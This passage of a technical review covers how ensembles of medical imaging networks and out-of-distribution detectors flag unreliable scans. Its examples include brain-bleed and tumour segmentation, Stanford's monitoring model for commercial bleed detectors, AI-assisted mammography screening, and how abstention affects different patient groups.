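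Excluding the 22 scans on which the ensemble had outlined nothing raised the mean to 0.450, more than half of that gain. Two-thirds of the 35 excluded scans had less than 5 mL of tumour, and their outlines had a mean Dice score of 0.01, so the filter discarded almost nothing useful. Its only benefit to those patients was to refer them to a radiologist.

Disagreement might have flagged many of the 22 empty outlines too. One of the five networks, run alone, produced empty outlines for only two of the 118 scans, although it skipped one of the ensemble's processing steps. The networks had probably marked small regions in different places, and these regions disappeared when the software averaged the networks' probabilities. Kutlu and colleagues did not compute Dice between pairs of networks, so this is a guess.

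They also tested whether a threshold set on one collection of patients would keep a similar share of another. They set one to keep 70% of a separate collection of 15 patients, then applied it to the 118. It kept 78% with the best design but only 41% with another design trained on the same patients.

Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging*, trained five-network ensembles at the University of California San Francisco to outline meningiomas, which are usually slow-growing brain tumours. They tested the ensembles on 353 patients from Duke University, without excluding scans by uncertainty. The median Dice score remained high, at 0.92 for an ensemble with one network design and 0.93 for one with three designs.

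The ensembles' uncertainty estimates held up less well. For each tumour, the system gave a range that should have contained the true volume 95% of the time. With the mixed designs, the range contained it for 93% of scans in San Francisco and 72.8% at Duke. With a single design, the figures were 87% and 60.6%. The Duke images, unlike those in the internal test, had the skull digitally removed, which may explain part of the drop. Wider ranges still tended to go with larger errors at Duke, so they could help to rank scans for review. But accepting every scan with a range below a fixed width would probably let through larger errors at Duke than in San Francisco.

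## Unfamiliar scans on which the networks agree

Finding unfamiliar scans and finding wrong answers are different jobs for a filter, because the two groups of scans overlap only partly.

| | Networks right | Networks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scan | Clear Alzheimer's disease on the hospital's usual scanner | Early Alzheimer's disease on the same scanner, read as healthy |
| Unfamiliar scan | Tumour outlined well on a new scanner | "Lung tumour" outlined on a CT scan of the abdomen |

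A filter for unfamiliar scans should exclude the bottom row, while a filter for errors should exclude the right-hand column. A hospital that excludes the bottom row discards accurate readings from its new scanner and keeps the missed early cases.

Networks can agree on many unfamiliar scans. In *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images*, Frolova, Vasiliuk and colleagues (2022) trained networks to outline vestibular schwannomas, benign tumours on the nerve for hearing and balance. The mean Dice score was 0.907 on familiar MRI scans and 0.878 on scans made with another scanner and protocol. A simple detector told the two sets apart perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. As a filter, the detector could have excluded every scan in the second set, even though the networks outlined those tumours nearly as well as the ones in familiar scans.

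Disagreement between networks is an imperfect test of whether a scan is unfamiliar. Suppose three networks all diagnose Alzheimer's disease from a small hippocampus, and chance in training has left them with cut-offs of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 mL. An ordinary patient with a hippocampus of 3.05 mL splits them two to one, though the scan is familiar. If someone sends an MRI of the heart by mistake, it contains no hippocampus, so all three networks compute a size near zero and report Alzheimer's disease with high confidence. Networks disagree when a measurement is near their cut-offs, and a very unfamiliar scan can give a measurement far from all of them.

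Published tests often cover only one of the two jobs. *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification* (Kurz, Hauser and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 22 studies. Many plotted accuracy against the share of images kept, and some tested the detection of unfamiliar images. The review also describes a table that sorts answers by whether they are correct and whether they are certain. The table shows how many confident errors remain, but not whether they came from unfamiliar scans or familiar ones.

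### Better detection, worse abstention

Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) separated the two jobs in a fetal ultrasound experiment, *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*. They started with a network that recognises which of four standard views an image shows (abdomen, brain, thigh bone or chest). They then used the same 8,963 images to train separate networks for three other tasks, which were to identify which of three scanner models had produced the image, the type of ultrasound image, and the mother's weight group. For each of the four tasks, they tried eight ways of calculating uncertainty, with five random starts each, which made 160 networks.

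The team tested these networks on two kinds of unfamiliar image. Some showed the same four views but came from another hospital source or from African clinics with less advanced scanners. Others showed different views of the fetus.

For the first kind, the scanner networks were the best detectors with almost every uncertainty method. A network that has learned to tell scanners apart responds to grain and texture, which vary between scanners. The view networks were best by a wide margin on different views from the home collection. The scanner networks did slightly better on different views from the other hospital source, perhaps because some of those images came from different probes or settings.

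Wong and colleagues then used each network's uncertainty to decide when the view classifier should abstain. The view networks' own uncertainty generally gave higher accuracy on the images kept, even for the other hospital and the African clinics, where the scanner networks had been better at detecting unfamiliar images. The researchers had expected the best detectors to give the highest accuracy here too. A change in texture may make an image unfamiliar without making a thigh bone hard to recognise.

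They conclude that a system for noticing changes in incoming data needs the best detector, while a system that refers doubtful cases to a clinician needs the best abstention score. One of their eight methods is called "ensemble", but it was a single network with several output layers that shared everything else. The experiment therefore does not show how separately trained networks would compare.

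### Agreement on the wrong organ

Networks trained for the same task often learn the same features, so on a scan of the wrong organ they may all find something that resembles their target. If a scan shows a disease that was missing from training, they may all choose the diagnosis it most resembles. Adding more networks cannot remove these shared errors, or some of the unanimous errors on brain bleeds.

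The most direct test with separately trained networks used head CT. In *Latent Transformer Models for out-of-distribution detection*, Graham, Tudosiu and colleagues (2023) trained five networks to outline bleeding in the brain, each on a different subset of their data. They also tested a single network and a network with dropout. They scored each region marked as a bleed by its average certainty across voxels.

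The team then gave the networks CT and MRI scans from ten other collections, covering organs such as the liver, lung, colon, prostate and heart. None contained a head CT, so every bleed the networks marked was false. With all three methods, the certainty scores of these false bleeds overlapped with those of real bleeds on normal head CT, so no cut-off could remove all the false ones and keep all the real ones. One likely cause is that blood is brighter than brain tissue on CT, and so are several abdominal organs after an injection of contrast dye.

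Graham and colleagues also damaged 47 head CT scans in 15 ways and measured how well certainty separated real bleeds from false ones. The table gives some of the AUROCs.

| Change to the head CT | One network | Five networks | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Added noise | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Slices deleted | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Skull removed | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
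| Background brightness changed | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Whole scan darkened | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that false bleeds tended to get higher certainty than real ones. On darkened scans, which a software fault could easily produce, five networks scored only slightly higher than one, and both were well below 0.5. The single network's lead on undamaged scans is misleading, because it marked many extra false bleeds with low certainty, and these are easy to rank below real ones. Pairwise Dice, the disagreement score that worked best for outlines in other tests, might have caught more false bleeds, but the study did not use it to compare the five outlines.

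A single network can also mark its target in the wrong part of the body. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2025) reports that a lung-tumour network marked at least one "lung tumour" on about two-thirds of CT scans of patients with kidney cancer, and on about two-thirds of scans of people with a healthy pancreas.

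Chest X-ray networks have the same problem with limbs. In *A knee cannot have lung disease*, Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022) describe how a mislabelled knee X-ray could reach a lung-disease network and put that patient ahead of someone with a collapsed lung in the queue. They tested a single network, rather than an ensemble, on X-rays of hands, arms and other body parts. Scores derived from its outputs separated these from chest films with AUROCs of only 0.67 to 0.79. They also report an AUROC of 0.5 for the network without a detector, but only because it has no way to reject an image.

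Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, also used single networks. Several of their detectors recognised limb X-rays and everyday pictures as unfamiliar to a chest X-ray network. They then tested the detectors on chest X-rays showing findings left out of training: an enlarged heart, a nodule, a mass or a collapsed lung. No detector was significantly more accurate than guessing on these images.

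Kurz and colleagues report that Berger and colleagues compared an ensemble, dropout, a distance method and ODIN on chest X-rays, and found that ODIN was the best at detecting unfamiliar images. ODIN slightly alters the image and rescales the network's outputs, and it needs only one network.

### Measuring distance from the training data

The alternatives mostly use a network's features, the numbers that its inner layers compute from a scan. These may still record that a scan is too dark or shows a different organ, even though the last layer keeps only what helps to choose between the diagnoses.

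The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a scan's features lie from the average training scan, allowing for how the features normally vary together:

1. Run the training scans through the network and record their features.
2. Calculate the mean $\mu$ of the features and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and which ones rise and fall together.
3. For a new scan with features $x$, calculate

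$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

4. Exclude the scan if $D$ is above a threshold.

Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A scan at (2, 2) has a Mahalanobis distance of about 2.1 from the mean, because the two features are often high together in training. A scan at (2, −2) has the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but its Mahalanobis distance is about 8.9, because one feature is almost never high when the other is low.

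The formula assumes that the training scans form a single oval cloud. A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this assumption by measuring the distance from the new scan to its $k$-th closest training scan. But the developer must store the features of the training scans wherever the detector runs, which privacy rules or company secrecy may prevent.

These distances are sensitive to how the developer prepares the features. Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*, calculated both distances for networks that outline the liver. With all the features of one network, the Mahalanobis calculation took about 2.6 hours to set up, used 75.5 gigabytes of memory, and predicted poor outlines with an AUROC of 0.48. After the team compressed the features to 256 numbers, the AUROC was 0.93.

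### Training a detector on unfamiliar examples

If developers can predict which kinds of unfamiliar images will appear, they can train a classifier to recognise them. Cao and colleagues found that their most accurate detector, on average, was a simple classifier trained on a diagnostic network's features to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. However, it could not detect the unseen chest diseases.

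Wollek and colleagues trained the chest X-ray network itself on 3,088 images that were not chest films, half X-rays of other body parts and half everyday photographs. The network had to give these images a low probability for every lung disease and for "no finding". The detector rejects an image if all the class probabilities are below their thresholds. The team calls this voting, but the votes come from the classes of one network. The AUROC was at least 0.998 on all three sets of limb and other X-rays, compared with 0.973 to 0.988 for the Mahalanobis distance. The network diagnosed chest films as accurately as before.

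The training examples need to be varied. When Wollek and colleagues used only hand X-rays, the network recognised other hands perfectly but reached an AUROC of just 0.71 on the mixed collection of body parts. Training on everyday photographs alone gave 0.94 on that collection, even with fewer images.

Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan's detector looks only near the suspected disease:

1. The lung-tumour network marks possible tumours on the CT scan.
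2. The software cuts out four cubes around the marked regions and computes 1,488 features for each.
3. A random forest, a group of 1,000 decision trees that vote, estimates whether each cube comes from an unfamiliar scan.
4. The software averages the four estimates.

The forest needs about 20 familiar and 20 unfamiliar scans for training. On scans of patients with blood clots in the lungs, it had an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.873 for the Mahalanobis distance on the same network's features. An average of several forests had an AUROC of 0.947 on CT scans of patients with COVID-19, a disease absent from the training scans, compared with 0.712 for the Mahalanobis distance.

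The averaged forests often failed when the marked region was small. Among scans with less than 4.32 mL marked as tumour, they missed 69% of those with blood clots and 64% of those with COVID-19. A doctor can also easily mistake a small mark for a real early tumour, so these misses are more serious than their small volume might make them seem. The study never used an ensemble of separately trained tumour networks.

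### Training a network for each new scan

Wagner, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *DIsoN*, turn the problem around and measure how hard it is to separate one new scan from the training data. If the scan is unfamiliar, a network should learn to pick it out quickly. The hospital holds the new scan and the developer holds the training scans, and neither sends images to the other:

1. Both sides start with the same network, which has to answer whether an image is the new scan or a training scan.
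2. The hospital trains its copy briefly on the new scan. The developer trains its copy on training scans that have the diagnosis predicted for the new scan.
3. The two sides exchange weights and average them, with 80% of the influence going to the developer's copy. Both continue from the result.
4. They stop when the averaged network has recognised the new scan in five successive checks and labels at least 85% of the training scans correctly.
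5. The number of rounds is the score, and a low number means that the scan is unfamiliar.

A network could memorise a single image, so the software randomly crops, flips or otherwise alters it during training. Without these changes, familiar and unfamiliar skin photographs took similar numbers of training rounds.

In three tests, the unfamiliar images were chest X-rays with pacemakers, skin photographs with rulers, and breast ultrasound images with written labels. DIsoN's AUROC averaged 0.79 on these tests, compared with 0.74 for the best competing method and 0.63 for the Mahalanobis distance. Its AUROC averaged 0.69 on tissue images from other tumour types, scanners or species, and 0.98 on images from quite different medical tests. DIsoN took between 40 seconds and four minutes per image, which would be acceptable for many routine scans but awkward in an emergency department. Wagner and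 colleagues did not compare DIsoN with an ensemble.

### Ensembles and distances on the same scans

Frolova and colleagues ran three separately trained networks alongside distance-based detectors on 11 tasks. The simplest detector, which used no network, counted how many of a scan's voxels fell into each of 150 brightness levels, then calculated the Mahalanobis distance between these counts and those of the training scans. Another detector compressed a network's features and measured the distance to the nearest training scan. The table gives AUROCs for finding unfamiliar scans.

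| Familiar scans | Unfamiliar scans | Three networks | Nearest features | Brightness counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT | Chest CT, other scanners | 0.547 | 0.592 | 0.994 |
| Chest CT | Head CT | 0.842 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Chest CT | Abdominal CT | 0.584 | 0.883 | 0.994 |
| Schwannoma MRI | Schwannoma MRI, other scanner | 0.797 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Schwannoma MRI | Glioma MRI, same scanner model | 0.465 | 0.933 | 1.000 |
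| Average of all 11 tasks | | 0.703 | 0.847 | 0.997 |

The ensemble was poor at detecting unfamiliar scans, even those of a different part of the body. It did better than a single network's confidence, which averaged 0.575, and using five or ten networks made no difference in early trials. But Frolova and colleagues averaged the disagreement over the whole scan, which can hide a local failure.

The detector probably achieved its near-perfect results for brightness by recognising each collection's scanners and processing more than its diseases. Brightness counts don't record where anything is in the scan, so a detector using them cannot recognise a tumour by its shape or position. A classifier using these counts identified which of six scanner and protocol groups a brain MRI came from with 98.9% accuracy.

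The ensemble did much better at finding bad outlines. Woodland and colleagues tested liver networks on 27 MRI scans and counted an outline as poor if its Dice score was below 0.95. Disagreement among five networks predicted poor outlines with an AUROC of 0.96. For a single network, the best Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour versions scored 0.93 and 0.94, and the network's own confidence scored 0.96. Dropout scored 1.00. These differences are small for 27 scans, and the team chose the best settings for the distance methods on the same scans. Each ensemble or network also drew its own outlines, so their errors were not identical.

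The distance scores were unusually high for six of the 27 scans, all from one patient whose large tumour had left parts of the liver missing. The detector correctly identified the patient's anatomy as unusual, but the quality of the outlines on those scans varied widely, so a high score did not show whether an outline was usable.

Confidence may predict poor outlines less well at another hospital. On 352 MRI scans from Houston Methodist, a newer liver network's confidence did so with an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.85 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.87 for nearest neighbours. The team used a looser limit of 0.80 there, under which only seven outlines counted as poor, and did not run an ensemble on these scans.

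### What the larger benchmarks add

Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 detectors that developers can add to a finished network. They grouped the detectors by whether they use the network's features, its outputs, or both. The table gives each group's average AUROC on the three OpenMIBOOD benchmarks.

| Information used | Tissue slides | Surgical video | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
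| Features and outputs | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Outputs | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The features contained much more information about unfamiliarity than the outputs, particularly on brain MRI. The best detector for brain MRI combined Mahalanobis distances from several layers of one network and had an AUROC above 0.98 for both stroke and brain-tumour scans. The detectors ranked differently on everyday photographs, so success on photographs is a poor reason to choose a detector for a hospital. Each benchmark used one classifier, so the results provide little evidence about disagreement between separately trained networks.

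The stroke result seems to contradict Cao and colleagues, whose detectors could not find new chest diseases, but the source of the images may explain the difference. Cao and colleagues took the familiar and unfamiliar chest films from the same collection, so only the disease could distinguish them. In OpenMIBOOD, the stroke and tumour scans came from other collections, which used different scanners and preparation. Țifrea and colleagues' ensemble showed the same pattern: it easily found X-rays from a second collection but was no better than guessing on new diseases within the NIH films. High detection rates for "new diseases" may therefore largely reflect new sources, whereas the worrying case for a hospital is a new disease on its usual scanner.

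### A two-stage filter

The two kinds of detector have different strengths, so a natural design uses them in sequence. An input check first removes scans of the wrong organ and badly damaged files. The ensemble then processes the remaining scans and abstains where its members disagree.

Suppose 1,000 scans arrive, 20 of them of the wrong body part. The ensemble keeps 70% of the 980 suitable scans and misreads 7% of those it keeps, which gives 48 errors among 686 scans. Its networks also agree on ten of the scans of the wrong body part, which raises the total to 58 errors among 696 scans, or 8.3%. An input check that removes all 20 and wrongly excludes 1% of the others would bring the error rate back to about 7% with almost no loss of coverage.

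Suppose 200 of the suitable scans come from a new scanner and the ensemble reads them as accurately as the others. A stricter input check that also excluded them would leave about 540 scans, with the error rate still at 7%. The first stage should therefore have a loose threshold, and the developer has to know how accurate the networks are on a new scanner before excluding its scans.

Graham and colleagues provide the best evidence that the stages can complement each other. Their input check compresses a head CT into 1,573 codes and uses a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to calculate how likely that sequence is. It separated normal head CT from all ten other collections with an AUROC of 1.00. It also perfectly detected scans with the skull removed, the background changed or the brightness reduced, which the ensemble's certainty scores had failed to detect. It missed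 weak noise and left-right flips, but the certainty scores worked fairly well on noisy and flipped scans.

The team also found that the least likely scans tended to have the most false bleeds. Excluding scans with a log-likelihood below −7,000 would have removed most of those with many false bleeds. Normal head CT scans averaged −5,803 with a standard deviation of 256, so this threshold would keep nearly all of them. But Graham and colleagues chose the threshold from the test results, and the damage to the scans was artificial. They recommend using the two stages together but don't report how many errors or scans would remain after both.

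Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan tested a simpler combination. Their system treated a scan as unfamiliar if the lung-tumour network marked nothing, and otherwise used the random forest. The AUROC for chest scans of patients without COVID-19 or lung cancer rose from 0.933 to 0.954. For kidney and pancreas scans it fell from 1.00 to 0.994, because the rule also flagged nearly 3% of familiar scans. This shows that a network's output can improve a feature-based check for some scans, but the rule used only whether one network had marked anything, rather than disagreement between networks.

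Merging the two signals into one score has worked less well. In OpenMIBOOD, detectors that used both features and outputs did worse on average than those that used features alone. Gogulapati's combination of entropy and feature distance also did worse than entropy alone. Running the checks in sequence avoids some of this problem because each check can have its own threshold. However, none of these studies measured accuracy on the retained scans and coverage for an input check followed by ensemble agreement.

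A scan of a disease absent from the training data, taken on the hospital's usual scanner, could still pass both stages. A check that responds mainly to organ, brightness and scanner would not flag it, and the networks could all give the same familiar diagnosis.

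## What happens to excluded scans in the clinic

An excluded scan still needs a diagnosis, so the filter leaves it to a person. How much work this adds depends on how the hospital uses the network. If a radiologist reads every scan anyway and the network offers a second opinion, exclusion only removes that opinion or adds a warning to it. If the network reads scans in place of a radiologist, each excluded scan joins the radiologist's queue. That queue can grow suddenly, as when the thyroid ultrasound system's review rate doubled on a new collection.

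### From a scan to a warning

Fang, Johnston and colleagues at Stanford University designed a filter for the first arrangement. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* describes their Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM), which checks commercial software for detecting bleeding in the brain on head CT. They posted the study as a preprint in May 2025, and *npj Digital Medicine* published it that October.

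Commercial detectors are usually closed products. A hospital sees the answer but not the network's features or probabilities, so it cannot use any check that depends on them. The EMM needs only the scan and the detector's yes-or-no answer. Its five members have different designs, and the team trained each of them separately on up to 18,370 head CT studies from a public competition. In the proposed workflow, a scan goes through these steps:

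1. The hospital's system sends the scan to the commercial detector and to the five networks.
2. The detector answers "bleed" or "no bleed", and so does each network.
3. The software counts how many of the five agree with the detector.
4. The radiologist opens the scan and sees the detector's answer with a green, yellow or red confidence level, as Carey, in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*, reports.
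5. On green, the radiologist can rely on the answer more than usual. On red, the radiologist may disregard it and read the scan in the conventional way, or ask a colleague for a second opinion.

The radiologist makes the diagnosis in every case. A red label marks a prediction as doubtful but leaves it on the screen, where it might still sway the radiologist. Other abstaining systems, such as the kind that *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes, hide uncertain predictions, so the doctor decides unaided.

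### Full agreement as a filter

Fang and colleagues tested the EMM on 2,919 past head CT studies from their own institution, 1,315 of them with bleeding. If full agreement is the condition for keeping an answer, the preprint's counts give this result:

| Networks that agreed with the detector | Detector right | Detector wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1,479 | 138 | 91.5% |
| Four or fewer | 848 | 454 | 65.1% |
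| All scans | 2,327 | 592 | 79.7% |

The rule keeps 55% of scans. It excludes 77% of the detector's errors and 36% of its correct answers, so disagreement among the networks is a useful warning, but about two in three of the excluded answers are correct.

The detector was much more accurate when it answered "bleed" than when it answered "no bleed", a difference that the average obscures. When all five networks agreed on "bleed", the detector was right on 632 scans and wrong on 21 (96.8% accuracy). When they agreed on "no bleed", it was right on 847 and wrong on 117 (87.9%). (The preprint is not explicit that the split is by the detector's answer, but no other reading matches the totals.) So 117 of the 138 unanimous errors were missed bleeds, and 12% of the scans that all six programs classified as clear showed bleeding.

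On visual review, most of the unanimous errors involved either extremely subtle bleeds or features that closely resemble blood. Calcium deposits and some tumours look bright on CT, as blood does. Subtle bleeds presumably account for most of the misses, and look-alikes for most of the false positives. Fang and colleagues worry that full agreement on a wrong answer could give doctors false confidence. In a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) note that physicians are more likely to use an output that comes with clear confidence information. The green label is meant to encourage that use, so a green label on a wrong answer is dangerous.

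The team could not find out whether the detector's makers had trained it on the same public scans as the five networks. The scans are licensed only for academic and non-commercial use, but any overlap would make the networks less independent of the detector they check.

The team also examined what drove agreement, using 281 scans in which radiologists had labelled many features. For scans with bleeding, the volume of blood mattered most. For scans without it, the main factors were brain volume, the patient's age and the rotation of the head. The team also tested the make of scanner, but it was not a leading factor. These results suggest that the EMM mostly separates obvious scans from difficult ones and does little to pick out unfamiliar scanners.

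### Confidence levels and false alarms

The EMM assigns one of three confidence levels instead of simply keeping or excluding each scan. Fang and colleagues set the limits separately for each answer, using radiologists' advice and the detector's accuracy at each level of agreement.

| Detector's answer | Increased confidence | Similar confidence | Decreased confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bleed" | 5 of 5 agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0 to 2 agree |
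| "No bleed" | 5 of 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | None agree |

A "no bleed" answer therefore gets the red label only if all five networks contradict it. The published rates imply that this happened for about 100 of the detector's 532 missed bleeds. For another 117, all five networks agreed with the "no bleed" answer. The networks were split on the remaining 315 or so, and in those cases the radiologist gets no particular warning.

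A looser limit would flag more of the missed bleeds, but it would also put red labels on more correct answers, which Fang and colleagues call false alarms. The numbers of false alarms and missed bleeds flagged depend on prevalence, the share of scans that show bleeding. The team resampled its scans to imitate prevalences of 30%, 15% and 5%. For comparison, in late 2024 bleeding appeared in about 35% of Stanford's inpatient scans, 9% of outpatient scans and 7% of emergency scans.

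At 5% prevalence, checking the red-labelled "bleed" answers raised the accuracy of all "bleed" answers by a relative 38%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.14%. For "no bleed" answers, the relative rise was only 0.41%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. Fang and colleagues conclude that the benefit of "no bleed" warnings clearly outweighs the false alarms only at 30% prevalence.

These percentages have different bases, so they are hard to compare. The next table converts them into approximate numbers per 1,000 scans.

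| Prevalence | "Bleed": errors corrected | "Bleed": false alarms | "No bleed": missed bleeds found | "No bleed": false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8 | 9 | 23 | 11 |
| 15% | 10 | 5 | 11 | 13 |
| 5% | 11 | 1 | 4 | 14 |

The case against "no bleed" warnings at low prevalence looks weaker in these terms. At 5% prevalence, a radiologist would take a second look at about 18 scans and find four missed bleeds. Many hospitals would accept that, because a missed bleed can do far more harm than a needless second look. But the calculation assumes the radiologist is always right on the second look. It also attributes every correction to the warning, although a radiologist who reads the whole scan anyway would find some of these bleeds without it.

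Prevalence also changes how reliable a green label is. If the detector and the networks behave the same way within each group of patients, the share of unanimous "no bleed" answers that are wrong falls from 12% in the test collection to about 7% at 30% prevalence and about 1% at 5% prevalence. The share falls because fewer patients have bleeding, not because the EMM is better at finding it. About 9% of patients with bleeding still get a unanimous "no bleed".

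### How many networks and how much data

Going from one network to four made the EMM better at finding the detector's errors. Adding a fifth improved one of the team's two measures but barely improved the other. Fang and colleagues suggest starting with four or five networks.

More training data generally helped too, with diminishing returns. The gains levelled off at about 10,000 studies according to the preprint, but at about a quarter of the collection, or some 4,600 studies, according to the policy brief. At a bleeding prevalence of 5%, small networks trained on 918 studies did best. The team's explanation is that large networks trained on the full collection had adapted too closely to its 41% rate of bleeding.

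Each new use of the EMM needs its own labelled scans, which are expensive. Carey reports in *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures* that a Stanford group led by Camila Gonzalez has since trained a monitor on the hospital's own CT scans and radiology reports, so it doesn't need structured labels.

Two networks are enough to form a simple filter. In *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs*, Jones Ortega, Memon and colleagues (2026) paired a classifier with a network that outlines tumours. On 750 test X-rays, the two agreed about whether a tumour was present on 605 (81%) and were right on 566 of those (93.6%). The rule gave no answer for the other 145. One network must be right whenever the two disagree, so their average accuracy over all the X-rays was about 85%. The dataset had no patient identifiers, so X-rays of one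 person may appear in both the training and test sets. Jones Ortega and colleagues describe the rule as a retrospective analysis, not a validated system for abstention.

### Radiologists' workload in breast screening

In breast screening, an abstaining system could save much more work, because many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a hybrid scheme that Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center simulated on 41,469 past Dutch examinations. The AI gives each examination a probability of cancer and an uncertainty score. If the uncertainty is low, the AI's result determines whether the woman comes back for more tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual.

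The team set the thresholds on half of the women and tested them on the other half. The AI's predictions were classed as certain for 38% of examinations. Radiologists would therefore make about 1,240 readings per 1,000 women instead of 2,000, not counting the extra readings that settle disagreements. The scheme detected 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 and 23.9 for standard reading. The AI's AUROC was 0.96 for certain predictions and 0.87 for uncertain ones.

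Reducing the number of readings may not reduce reading time by the same proportion, because radiologists would still read the examinations that are hard for the AI, and these may take longer than average. Verboom wants further research, ideally a prospective trial, to measure the effect on reading time. She also told AJMC (2025) that the numbers would differ in the United States, where a single radiologist reads most mammograms.

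The best uncertainty score was the entropy of an averaged probability of cancer. Because this measures confidence rather than disagreement, the result is not evidence for a disagreement filter. Predictions made with high certainty could also be wrong. The AI classified one 52-year-old woman's mammogram as normal with high certainty, but radiologists had found calcium deposits that turned out to be an early, non-invasive cancer.

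### Prospective studies

The strongest evidence would come from prospective studies, in which researchers plan the test in advance and follow new patients. Several now exist for AI in breast screening, but they used other rules. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, radiologists did not read the roughly two-thirds of mammograms that the AI rated as low risk. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that cancer detection rose by 15% and recalls by nearly as much. This scheme sorts women by risk, whereas the Dutch one sorts examinations by the AI's certainty. Cancer rates were similar among the Dutch scheme's certain and uncertain examinations (9.8 and 8.6 per 1,000).

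The British GEMINI study used AI as a safety net. At least two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's output. If they decided against recall but the AI recommended it, two or three senior readers reviewed the mammogram again, with the suspicious areas marked. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that a team member timed these reviews with a stopwatch. A prospective test of an ensemble filter would also need to measure review time for the scans the filter excludes.

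Neither study tested disagreement among separately trained networks. The evidence for ensemble filters in this and the earlier sections comes from past scans, so it cannot show whether radiologists would look more carefully after a red label, look less carefully after a green one, or start ignoring the labels after many false alarms.

### Which patients are excluded

A filter can treat patient groups unequally by excluding one group's scans more often, so that those patients benefit less from the system, or by keeping more wrong answers for one group than for another.

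Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, explain the second problem with a quantity called the margin. The margin $M$ of an answer is the network's confidence if the answer is right, and minus the confidence if it is wrong. A system with threshold $\tau$ abstains when the margin is between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, so its retained accuracy is

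$$A(\tau)=\frac{P(M\ge\tau)}{P(M\ge\tau)+P(M\le-\tau)}$$

Suppose the margins in each of three groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is also 1.

| Average margin | Accuracy, all scans | Coverage | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

Abstention helps the first group most, and the accuracy gap between the first two groups widens from 24 to 28 points. In the third group, most answers are wrong and the confident ones are wrong even more often, so abstention lowers accuracy. If the third group is small, accuracy over all patients still rises.

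Jones and colleagues found similar patterns in five datasets, including one of 156,848 chest X-rays used to test whether a network could detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to rely on the tube as a sign of fluid. It then tends to miss patients who have fluid but no tube, the most important ones to detect because they may be undiagnosed and untreated. As the network abstained more, average accuracy rose, but accuracy in the worst group rose only slightly at some levels of coverage and fell at others.

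To check whether the group's lower starting accuracy alone explained this, the team compared the real filters with a hypothetical one that kept the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chose them without regard to group. The real filters, which used the confidence of a single network or of a network with dropout, did clearly worse for the worst group. Separately trained networks that all rely on the tube would fail in the same way.

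As a remedy, Jones and colleagues trained networks to do about equally well in every group before any filtering, and abstention then improved accuracy in all the groups. But this training requires developers to know which group each training scan belongs to.

Uneven exclusion also appears in several medical studies. In the Dutch mammography study, the AI was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts. Two people would still read their scans, so exclusion might not harm them unless it meant a longer wait. Fang and colleagues report in a policy brief that the EMM's performance differed by gender, age and race, but they give no figures. They suggest that some groups were under-represented in the training data.

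Abstention can also reveal a gap between patient groups that was not apparent before. In *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026), a model that predicted which hospital patients would get worse had an AUROC of 0.82 for patients aged 18 to 45 and 0.83 for those over 60. On a version of AUROC that allows for abstention, it scored 0.72 for the younger group and 0.86 for the older group.

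One possible cause is using the same cut-off for every patient. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared false positive rates in diagnostic models used this way. The rates differed significantly between men and women in 106 of 117 models, although the AUROC differed significantly in only 28. The rates differed by age in all 117. A model can therefore rank patients about equally well in two groups but produce more false alarms in one of them when both have the same cut-off. A shared cut-off on a disagreement score could have the same effect.

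Developers can also build fairness into the decision to abstain. In *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), a gating network sends each skin image either to a clinician or to one of two models, each specialised in a different group of patients. When the models handled about half the images, the gate sent roughly 30% of those to the model for the group the patient did not belong to, and that model still performed adequately on them.

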